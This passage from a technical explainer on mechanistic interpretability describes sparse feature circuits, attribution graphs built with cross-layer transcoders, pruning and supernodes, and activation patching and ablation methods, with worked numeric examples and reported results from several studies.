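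4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes. An edge's score is the change in the upstream feature, times the change in the downstream feature per unit of the upstream one, times the change in the metric per unit of the downstream one. With values of 3, 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.9. An edge that skips over a component needs a correction. If 0.2 of that 0.5 passes through an MLP feature in between, the direct edge gets only 3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. A second, lower threshold removes the weak edges.

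5. Read the result. A person labels each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then groups features that do similar jobs.

The threshold in step 3 largely determines which features enter the circuit. In a similar set-up, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores. It is therefore better to report faithfulness over a range of thresholds than for a single circuit.

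Edge scores are less reliable if an intervention switches features on or off. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of features active, those with the highest scores for the input. Suppose it keeps two, and three features score 5, 4 and 3.8. If an upstream change lowers the 4 to 3.5, the second feature switches off and the third switches on. A linear estimate instead predicts that the second feature weakens slightly and the third stays off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that repeating the selection after the estimated change greatly improves predictions. It is not yet known whether this leads to more faithful circuits.

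### The subject-verb agreement experiment

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, using a subject-verb agreement benchmark that Arora and colleagues later reused. The benchmark covers simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase, agreement inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), and agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like").

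They measured faithfulness using mean ablation on pairs not used in the search. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons in the same way.

| Model | Feature nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it | Neurons to ablate to eliminate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 100 or fewer | About 1,500 | Hundreds |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 500 | About 50,000 | Thousands |

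Ablating only a few of the feature nodes was enough to eliminate the behaviour, even with all the error nodes left in place.

The contrast with neurons is much weaker than it looks, because the study measured neurons after the projection back to the residual stream, which Arora and colleagues showed makes neuron circuits larger. The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the search sentences. The scores therefore don't test how the circuit first recognises a singular or plural subject.

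Results also differ greatly between structures, which the averages don't show. For agreement across a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia, to get a diagram small enough to label by hand. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, as did the equivalent Gemma circuit, which had 223 nodes.

Both diagrams show two routes. On the first, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form. The second starts the same way, but features that detect clause boundaries help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model must predict the verb. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. This algorithm is plausible, and Pythia's circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with its circuit for relative clauses. But the labelled nodes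 account for about a fifth of the behaviour, so the diagrams support the existence of these routes but don't establish that the models mainly use them for the task.

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons from Pythia were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.3, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. Neurons from the circuit averaged 30.2, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from one Slack channel, so a broader group might have disagreed more. They also tended to describe what a text was about and miss the grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns, that an agreement circuit depends on.

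Removing the error nodes showed how much of the behaviour the features had missed. Removing the residual stream error nodes made performance collapse, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern with RelP. The difference makes sense because the residual stream carries everything that later layers receive, whereas an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it.

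The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined the same relative-clause task in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the residual error nodes destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The post suggested, but could not confirm, that information in the early errors becomes features that later SAEs can represent.

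### Attempts to reuse the method

Marks and colleagues then generated thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviours and removed unwanted features from a classifier, but other researchers have had more trouble.

In a LessWrong post, David Udell used the method to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small. For each of five prompts, he examined the feature with the largest effect just before the output. That feature promoted the model's top prediction in only two cases: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames of people called Michael. After "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", it promoted code. Tracing the two successful features further back didn't help, because the strongest influences on them were features with no clear meaning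 and a feature for casual exclamations.

Udell concludes that SAEs trained separately at each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary. The result is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the project didn't try such a dictionary on the same prompts. The project also used single prompts without a contrast, which includes machinery that the model uses on nearly any text. That could explain why some of the same upstream features appeared for both the bracket and "question". Researchers repeating the experiment should start with contrast pairs.

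The number of SAEs becomes a problem for large models, since a model with 80 layers needs 240 at three per layer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, instead used four SAEs, all in the residual stream and roughly ten layers apart. It left out the error nodes, partly because a worse SAE passes more information through its error and so can appear to need fewer nodes. It also replaced thresholds with a learned mask, which trains an on/off switch for every feature at the same time. Training pushes the circuit to match the full model's logit difference with as few features as possible.

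One task was to predict what Python returns when it looks up a name in a dictionary, including the error message if the name is missing. Selecting features by integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance on this task, while learned masks did much better. The two methods performed more similarly on subject-verb agreement. These results suggest that scoring features one by one works less well when a task depends on many features acting together, but they are weak evidence about the original method with its full set of SAEs and error nodes.

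High faithfulness is weak evidence here, because a mask trained to match the model's output could include features that the model doesn't normally rely on. The team's prediction from the circuit is more convincing. The circuit seemed to identify whether a name was in the dictionary by detecting any repeated token, so the team wrote a dictionary in which the name appeared as a value instead of a key. Looking up the name should then produce an error, but the model's top answer was a number, with a probability of 66%, compared with only 8% for the error message.

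Using so few SAEs shows which information the model needs at four points, but not where the model computes it. It also inflates some circuits. In the indirect-object task, each name needs a feature in every SAE just to pass through the model, even if the layers between SAEs do nothing with it.

### Why a strongly active feature may not matter

Causal estimates are needed because the features that are most active, or whose activity best predicts the behaviour, may have no effect on it. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but later layers use only the second. The first predicts the output just as well, but changing it doesn't affect the output.

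Discovery scores rank features by how their activations vary with a behaviour across prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how often these scores mislead. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd altered the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". Gradient estimates of the two effects were close to the measured values. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but their wider tests covered four models and eleven tasks.

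For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation, was right in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. When they pushed the model along a feature's direction by an amount based on the feature's highest activation, the gradient nearly always had the right sign. But at five times that amount, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half.

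A large causal score still doesn't show what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first feature connected to later features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green", while the second connected to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex code for green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

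They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to try to pick out that one, where a score of 0 meant always ranking it first and 1 meant always ranking it last. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it saw the tokens each feature promotes as well. Random guessing would average 0.5, so on this small sample the activating texts alone were barely better than chance.

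## Proposing a circuit by tracing an attribution graph

Gradient scores for SAE features are estimates, partly because an effect that passes through an MLP layer depends on thousands of nonlinear functions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem by building a substitute for the model in which features affect each other linearly, so that researchers can calculate each direct effect exactly. They then traced the circuit inside the substitute. But the substitute may not work the same way as the model.

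The method produces an attribution graph for one prediction on one prompt, and it does not need a contrast pair. Ameisen and colleagues developed it on 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

### Training the transcoder

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. At layer 3, for example, its features' activations are

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

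Here x₃ is the residual stream, and each row of the encoder matrix E₃ is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. The predicted output of the layer-3 MLP combines features from layers 1 to 3:

ŷ₃ = D₁,₃a₁ + D₂,₃a₂ + D₃,₃a₃

Each decoder matrix D contains the directions in which the features of one layer write to another.

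Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. Each feature's penalty is proportional to tanh(c × decoder length × activation), where c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strong feature adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the decoder length in the formula, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

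The largest transcoders for the two models had these properties:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, and that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours. The compute is manageable for smaller models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

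### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with the outputs of all the MLP layers replaced by the transcoder's predictions. Its attention heads run as usual. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors build up across layers, because a poor prediction at layer 3 changes the input to the features at layer 4.

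A substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, in two steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream. The local replacement model uses these recorded values and doesn't recompute them.

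2. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants become the graph's error nodes.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. If the true output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, the error is 1. If a useless transcoder predicted −2, the error would be 7, and adding it would still give 5. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, and researchers need to measure how much the errors contribute to the output.

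### Calculating the edges

The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

The virtual weight is how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input. For example, a feature in layer 2 might write (1, 0) to the MLP output of layer 2 and (0.5, 0.5) to that of layer 3 for each unit of activation. These add up to (1.5, 0.5) in the stream. If a target in layer 4 reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight, ignoring normalisation, is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. If the source's activation is 2, the edge weight is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6.

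If the source is at an earlier token, its output can reach the target only through attention heads. A layer-4 head that gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.5 and copies what it reads unchanged would carry half the signal, so the edge would be 1.3. The full virtual weight sums the contributions of every such route, including routes through several heads in a row.

The MLP, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators would normally make these effects nonlinear. The transcoder replaces the MLP, and the local replacement model holds the attention patterns and denominators constant. Only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and another's input, so a target's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If the target above receives 2.6 from the source, 0.9 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error node, its input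 is 3.0.

The sum is exact, but an edge's value can differ from the effect of removing its source. Without the source, the target's input would be 0.4. If the target's threshold is 1, it would switch off, and its activation would fall by 3.0 instead of 2.6. In the real model, removing the source could also change where the heads attend. An edge therefore gives the source's contribution on this prompt, which is different from the indirect effect that patching measures.

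The calculation needs one backward pass for each target, which gives all of that target's incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that starts tracing from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already account for 95% of the probability. Users can also start from the difference between two logits.

The part of a virtual weight that doesn't pass through attention is the same on every prompt, so in principle researchers could draw one wiring diagram for the whole transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found such diagrams hard to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, and some pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights linked it to features with no clear connection to games. An attribution graph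 for one prompt leaves out most of these links, because an inactive feature has no outgoing edges.

### Adding up indirect influence

A feature in an early layer often affects the output mainly through other features. To measure its total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. In a small graph with one feature, f, the edges might be:

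| Target | From the prompt | From an error node | From f |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Output | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The prompt's influence on the output is 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 through f, for a total of 0.70. The error node acts only through f, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. These two totals add up to 1 because every path starts at a node without inputs. The influence of f is 0.75, which overlaps with the other two figures because f only passes on what it receives.

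For a large graph, the same calculation uses a matrix A that holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The second form follows because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I. The series always ends, since edges only run forwards through the model. When a graph includes several possible next tokens, a node's overall influence is the average of its influence on each of them, weighted by their probabilities.

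Taking absolute values discards the difference between raising and lowering the output. If a feature receives +3 from one source and −3 from another, the two cancel, but each counts as half of its input. Influence helps find the nodes most involved in a prediction, but a researcher has to go back to the signed edges to see whether a node raises or lowers the output.

### Measuring how much the errors contribute

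Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define the replacement score as the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), calculate it from the influence totals:

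replacement score = influence from the prompt / (influence from the prompt + influence from errors)

In the small graph this is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70.

According to Der and colleagues, the graph completeness score is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that come from features or the prompt instead of errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the small graph, the output has a weight of 1 and receives no input directly from errors, so its share is 1. For f, the weight is 0.75 and the share is 0.60. The score is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.83.

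The completeness score gives partial credit to a node that gets some of its input from errors, while the replacement score falls with every step at which errors enter. In a chain of five nodes that each take 90% of their input from the node before and 10% from an error, graph completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A high graph completeness score also doesn't mean that the circuit is complete in the sense defined earlier, because a backup that is inactive on this prompt affects neither score.

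### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The two scores help to show why Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones, whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer. They give these figures for 18L, with 10 million features of each kind:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
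| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Graph completeness is nearly equal, so the main advantage is that cross-layer paths are shorter. If every node took 20% of its input from errors, a path of 2.3 steps would keep about 60% of its influence and a path of 3.7 steps about 44%. The path lengths and scores come from different example prompts, so this only roughly explains the gap.

In one example, the model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

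Shortening the path makes the graph easier to read but may hide a real process. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness, meaning it gets the right outputs by a different process.

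Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores, and on GPT-2 this held even when both kinds had about the same number of parameters, though the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. They also trained a per-layer variant further to make the replacement model's outputs match GPT-2's more closely. This lowered the KL divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. A closer match in outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that features explain more of the computation.

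Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the figures for 18L, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with neurons, after setting weak neuron activations to zero. Both kinds of transcoder balanced reconstruction error, number of active units and interpretability much better than the neurons did. That comparison doesn't settle the more recent argument for neuron circuits, because Arora and colleagues used a different tracing method and didn't remove weak activations in this way.

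### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning procedure first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

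Pruned nodes count as errors when researchers recalculate the scores. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym, "IASG", to four different levels:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or 0.0004 per node removed. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default threshold of 80% is a choice about readability, and Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. If an explanation depends on a feature being absent from the graph, it is sensible to check whether the feature reappears at 90% or 95%.

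Researchers can also limit the number of nodes by training the transcoder to use fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining this with pruning works better. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

Pruning is less effective on long texts because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. Der and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. They estimate that the graph for a ten-turn, 250-token conversation would have about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for ordinary SAEs. For a real 14-turn conversation, pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. That was still too many to read, so they selected the important ones by hand.

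### Reading the graph for an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues show how to read a graph using the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model must construct the acronym instead of recalling it. For each node, an interactive display shows the strongest inputs and outputs, texts on which its feature is active, and the tokens the feature promotes.

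The easiest nodes to label are at the two ends of the graph. Input features, common in early layers, activate on particular words, such as "Digital". Output features, common in late layers, promote particular tokens, such as "DAG", and have labels like "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them often requires looking at their neighbours in the graph as well as example texts. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They still made mistakes. While studying addition, they at first mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums that end in 5.

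After labeling the nodes, the researchers look for nodes with the same function. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combine them into a supernode. They also combine six features that promote D as the next letter into the supernode "say D_". The supernode "say _A", for an A in second place, contains only one feature.

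The simplified graph has three main paths to "DAG", one from each word that supplies a letter:

- "Digital" activates "say D_".
- "Analytics" activates "say _A".
- "Group" activates features that promote a G in the last place.

These letter features then activate "say DAG", partly through an intermediate supernode, "say DA_". Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry there without passing through another MLP layer. Separate features that recognise that the text is in the middle of an acronym, and that the acronym started with N, also promote "DAG". This is consistent with the prompt already containing the first letter. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph does not explain because the attention patterns are frozen.

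An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the target group's features. Features that get more of their input from outside the group have more weight, because the rest mostly repeat input from other features in the group.

### Why the grouping was manual

Supernodes are needed partly because of how dictionaries divide up concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model writes the word, and larger transcoders had more specific features. A graph therefore tends to contain several narrow features where an explanation needs one broader unit.

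The researchers tried to group features automatically, by the similarity of their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph. Neither method produced all the groupings they needed. One likely reason is that the right grouping depends on what is being explained. The three "Digital" features belong together in an explanation of the letter D, but their differences might matter in an explanation of how the model chooses between capital and lower-case letters.

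Some groupings would look wrong on other prompts. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Including this last feature is reasonable if it promotes "basketball" on this prompt. But someone who already has an explanation in mind could justify many groupings this way, and Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were. Writing down the reason for each grouping, such as shared inputs or effects, makes it easier for others to dispute it.

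They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain. The diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The graph completeness score of a pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to a diagram drawn from it. Neuronpedia, a website where people can create and share these graphs, partly solves this problem. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), it calculates both scores for a selected subgraph and counts only the grouped features as explained.

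### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library developed by two participants in its fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Decode Research with connecting it to Neuronpedia. The library calculates and displays attribution graphs and lets users change feature activations. It initially supported only two small models, Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. By November 2025 it worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion. The library doesn't train transcoders, so someone must still train them before it can be used to study a new model.

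Other groups have used the open tools to reproduce some of Anthropic's findings. In Gemma-2-2B, the graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" includes features for Texas, which activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that the graph also contains direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to rely only partly on the intermediate step, and a diagram showing only the route through Texas would omit the direct paths.

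### Treating the graph as a set of hypotheses

The edges are exact only for the local replacement model. Whether they also describe the original model has to be tested, so Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs circuit hypotheses. Across 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graph is therefore a good guide to which interventions to try, but individual links can still be wrong.

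The choice of dictionary also affects which hypotheses a researcher sees. In the 14-turn conversation that Der and colleagues studied, the model eventually produced repetitive nonsense. With turn-averaged features, they traced this output back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons. With ordinary per-token features, they traced it to features for chemical names and the JSON data format. The first account is more plausible, but it may not be closer to what the model did, and this was a single conversation.

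Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To make a general claim about acronyms, a researcher would need to trace graphs for many invented organisations and check whether the same kinds of features play the same roles.

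If the "DAG" graph is right about the original prompt, suppressing the "Analytics" features should weaken "say _A" and "say DA_" and make "DAG" less likely, while changing "say D_" much less. If "say D_" weakens as much as the other two, the separate paths in the diagram are wrong, even if the model stops writing "DAG".

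## Testing a proposed circuit by changing activations

Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the "DAG" circuit in 18L. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Both results fit the graph. How strongly such results support the proposed circuit depends on what other results were possible, which activations the researchers changed, and what they replaced them with.

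### Writing the test down first

A good test has four steps:

1. Write down which downstream features and outputs should change, in which direction, and which should stay about the same.
2. Fix the feature labels, the groups, the strength of the intervention and the layers it covers.
3. Change the activations in the original model and measure everything on the list.
4. Repeat the intervention on a control, such as the same number of random features from the same layers.

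In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) settled their feature labels and groups before measuring any effects of changing activations. This stops researchers from regrouping a feature because of how it responded.

Tests that change activations need a control, because a large enough disturbance will spoil most answers. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) edited features in Gemma-2-2B to turn one answer into another, such as one state's capital into another's. As a control, they edited the same number of random features in each layer, excluding any from the groups they had labelled. In three of their four tasks, editing the random features suppressed the original answer more than editing the labelled ones did, but it rarely produced the intended new answer. Suppressing the original answer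 is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, while producing a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

Researchers can also test a circuit by predicting that a change will have no effect. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, and found a feature that seemed to hold back cat features when the prompt asked for a dog. Reversing this feature alone shouldn't produce a cat, because other features still represent the dog, and it produced none in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36. Without this last result, the absence of cats in the first test might only have meant that the feature did nothing. The people who labelled the images didn't know which intervention had produced them.

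Outperforming random features is easy, so Mazur and colleagues also compared their graph with simpler ways of choosing features. They tried to make the model draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. Each method changed four features, one of which was always the same. Choosing the other three from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% when choosing features that tend to be active at the same time as the fixed one. This difference was not statistically significant. Changing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the other method.

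### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can patch activations in either direction between the two prompts of a contrast pair. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted". Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the activation that was replaced. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

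The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

| | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
| C needs only one of them | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

Corrupting one component at a time finds parts that work together but misses parts that can replace each other, such as backups, while restoring one at a time finds those but misses parts that work together.

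Heimersheim and Nanda also show how restoring can make a circuit look too small. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and promotes "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Someone who only restored activations would conclude that the circuit was just that neuron.

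Neither test shows how components are connected. If components A and B both matter, A may act through B, or it may act on the output directly while B receives A's output and adjusts the strength of the result. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component receives from another. If changing only what the output receives directly from A affects the output, there is a direct link between them.

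Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for a circuit by patching single components on prompts that differ only slightly. They recommend confirming a circuit by corrupting everything outside it at once, on prompts that vary every property the hypothesis involves.

### What to put in the activation's place

Without a contrast pair, researchers usually replace an activation with zero, its average over a set of prompts, or its value on a randomly chosen prompt, which is called resampling. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth option, the constant that damages the model's output least on average. This constant is initialized at the average and then trained.

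They point out that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Two invented components show the difference. One has a value of 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the rest, and the output equals that value. The other has a value of −3 or 3 equally often, but later layers use only its size, so the output is always 3. The average squared change in the output is then:

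| Replacement | Value is 4 or 6 | Value is −3 or 3, only size used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 9 |
| Average | 1 | 9 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

When the value is 4 or 6, the output depends on it, and replacing it with any constant causes damage of at least 1. Using zero adds another 25, all of it from spoofing. When the value is −3 or 3, the output doesn't depend on which it is, so a fair test should show no damage. Replacing the value with zero or the average does show damage, because both insert 0, a value the component never takes.

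Li and Janson measured the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant caused 33.0% as much loss as replacing it with the average, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 11.1% as much as setting it to zero. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three older methods was therefore spoofing. Using the activation's value from a matched prompt with different names came much closer to the best constant, which caused 88.9% as much loss.

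Matched prompts have a different weakness, because everything the two prompts share stays in place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and less complete. This may be because the shared activations outside the circuit still helped the model perform the task.

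Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives a reason to prefer resampling when testing whether a component is irrelevant. The claim is usually that the component carries no information relevant to the task, which is weaker than saying the model would work without it. Resampling tests this weaker claim because it keeps the component's values in their normal range and removes only their connection to the current prompt.

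Activations from a matched prompt are a sensible replacement for studying how a model handles one property, and resampled activations are sensible for testing whether a component carries any relevant information. Replacing activations with the best constant is more useful for ranking components by importance, but researchers should fit the constant on different prompts from the ones they test. They should also report which replacement they used, because a circuit's score can depend on it.

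### Suppressing, amplifying and substituting features

Features allow finer interventions, because researchers can change one feature's contribution and leave the rest of the MLP output alone, including the error. They usually multiply the feature's activation by a number M, which changes the output by

(M − 1) × activation × decoder direction

Suppose the activation is 2 and the direction is (1, 0). Setting the multiplier M to 0 removes the feature and changes the output by (−2, 0). Setting M to −1 reverses the feature's contribution and changes the output by (−4, 0). An M above 1 amplifies the feature. In a substitution, researchers suppress one group of features and activate another, often one found on a different prompt.

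Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed features, because removing them often didn't change the model's prediction. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest keeps working when they are removed. This is also a reason to change whole groups of features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most cross-layer transcoder features had no effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect.

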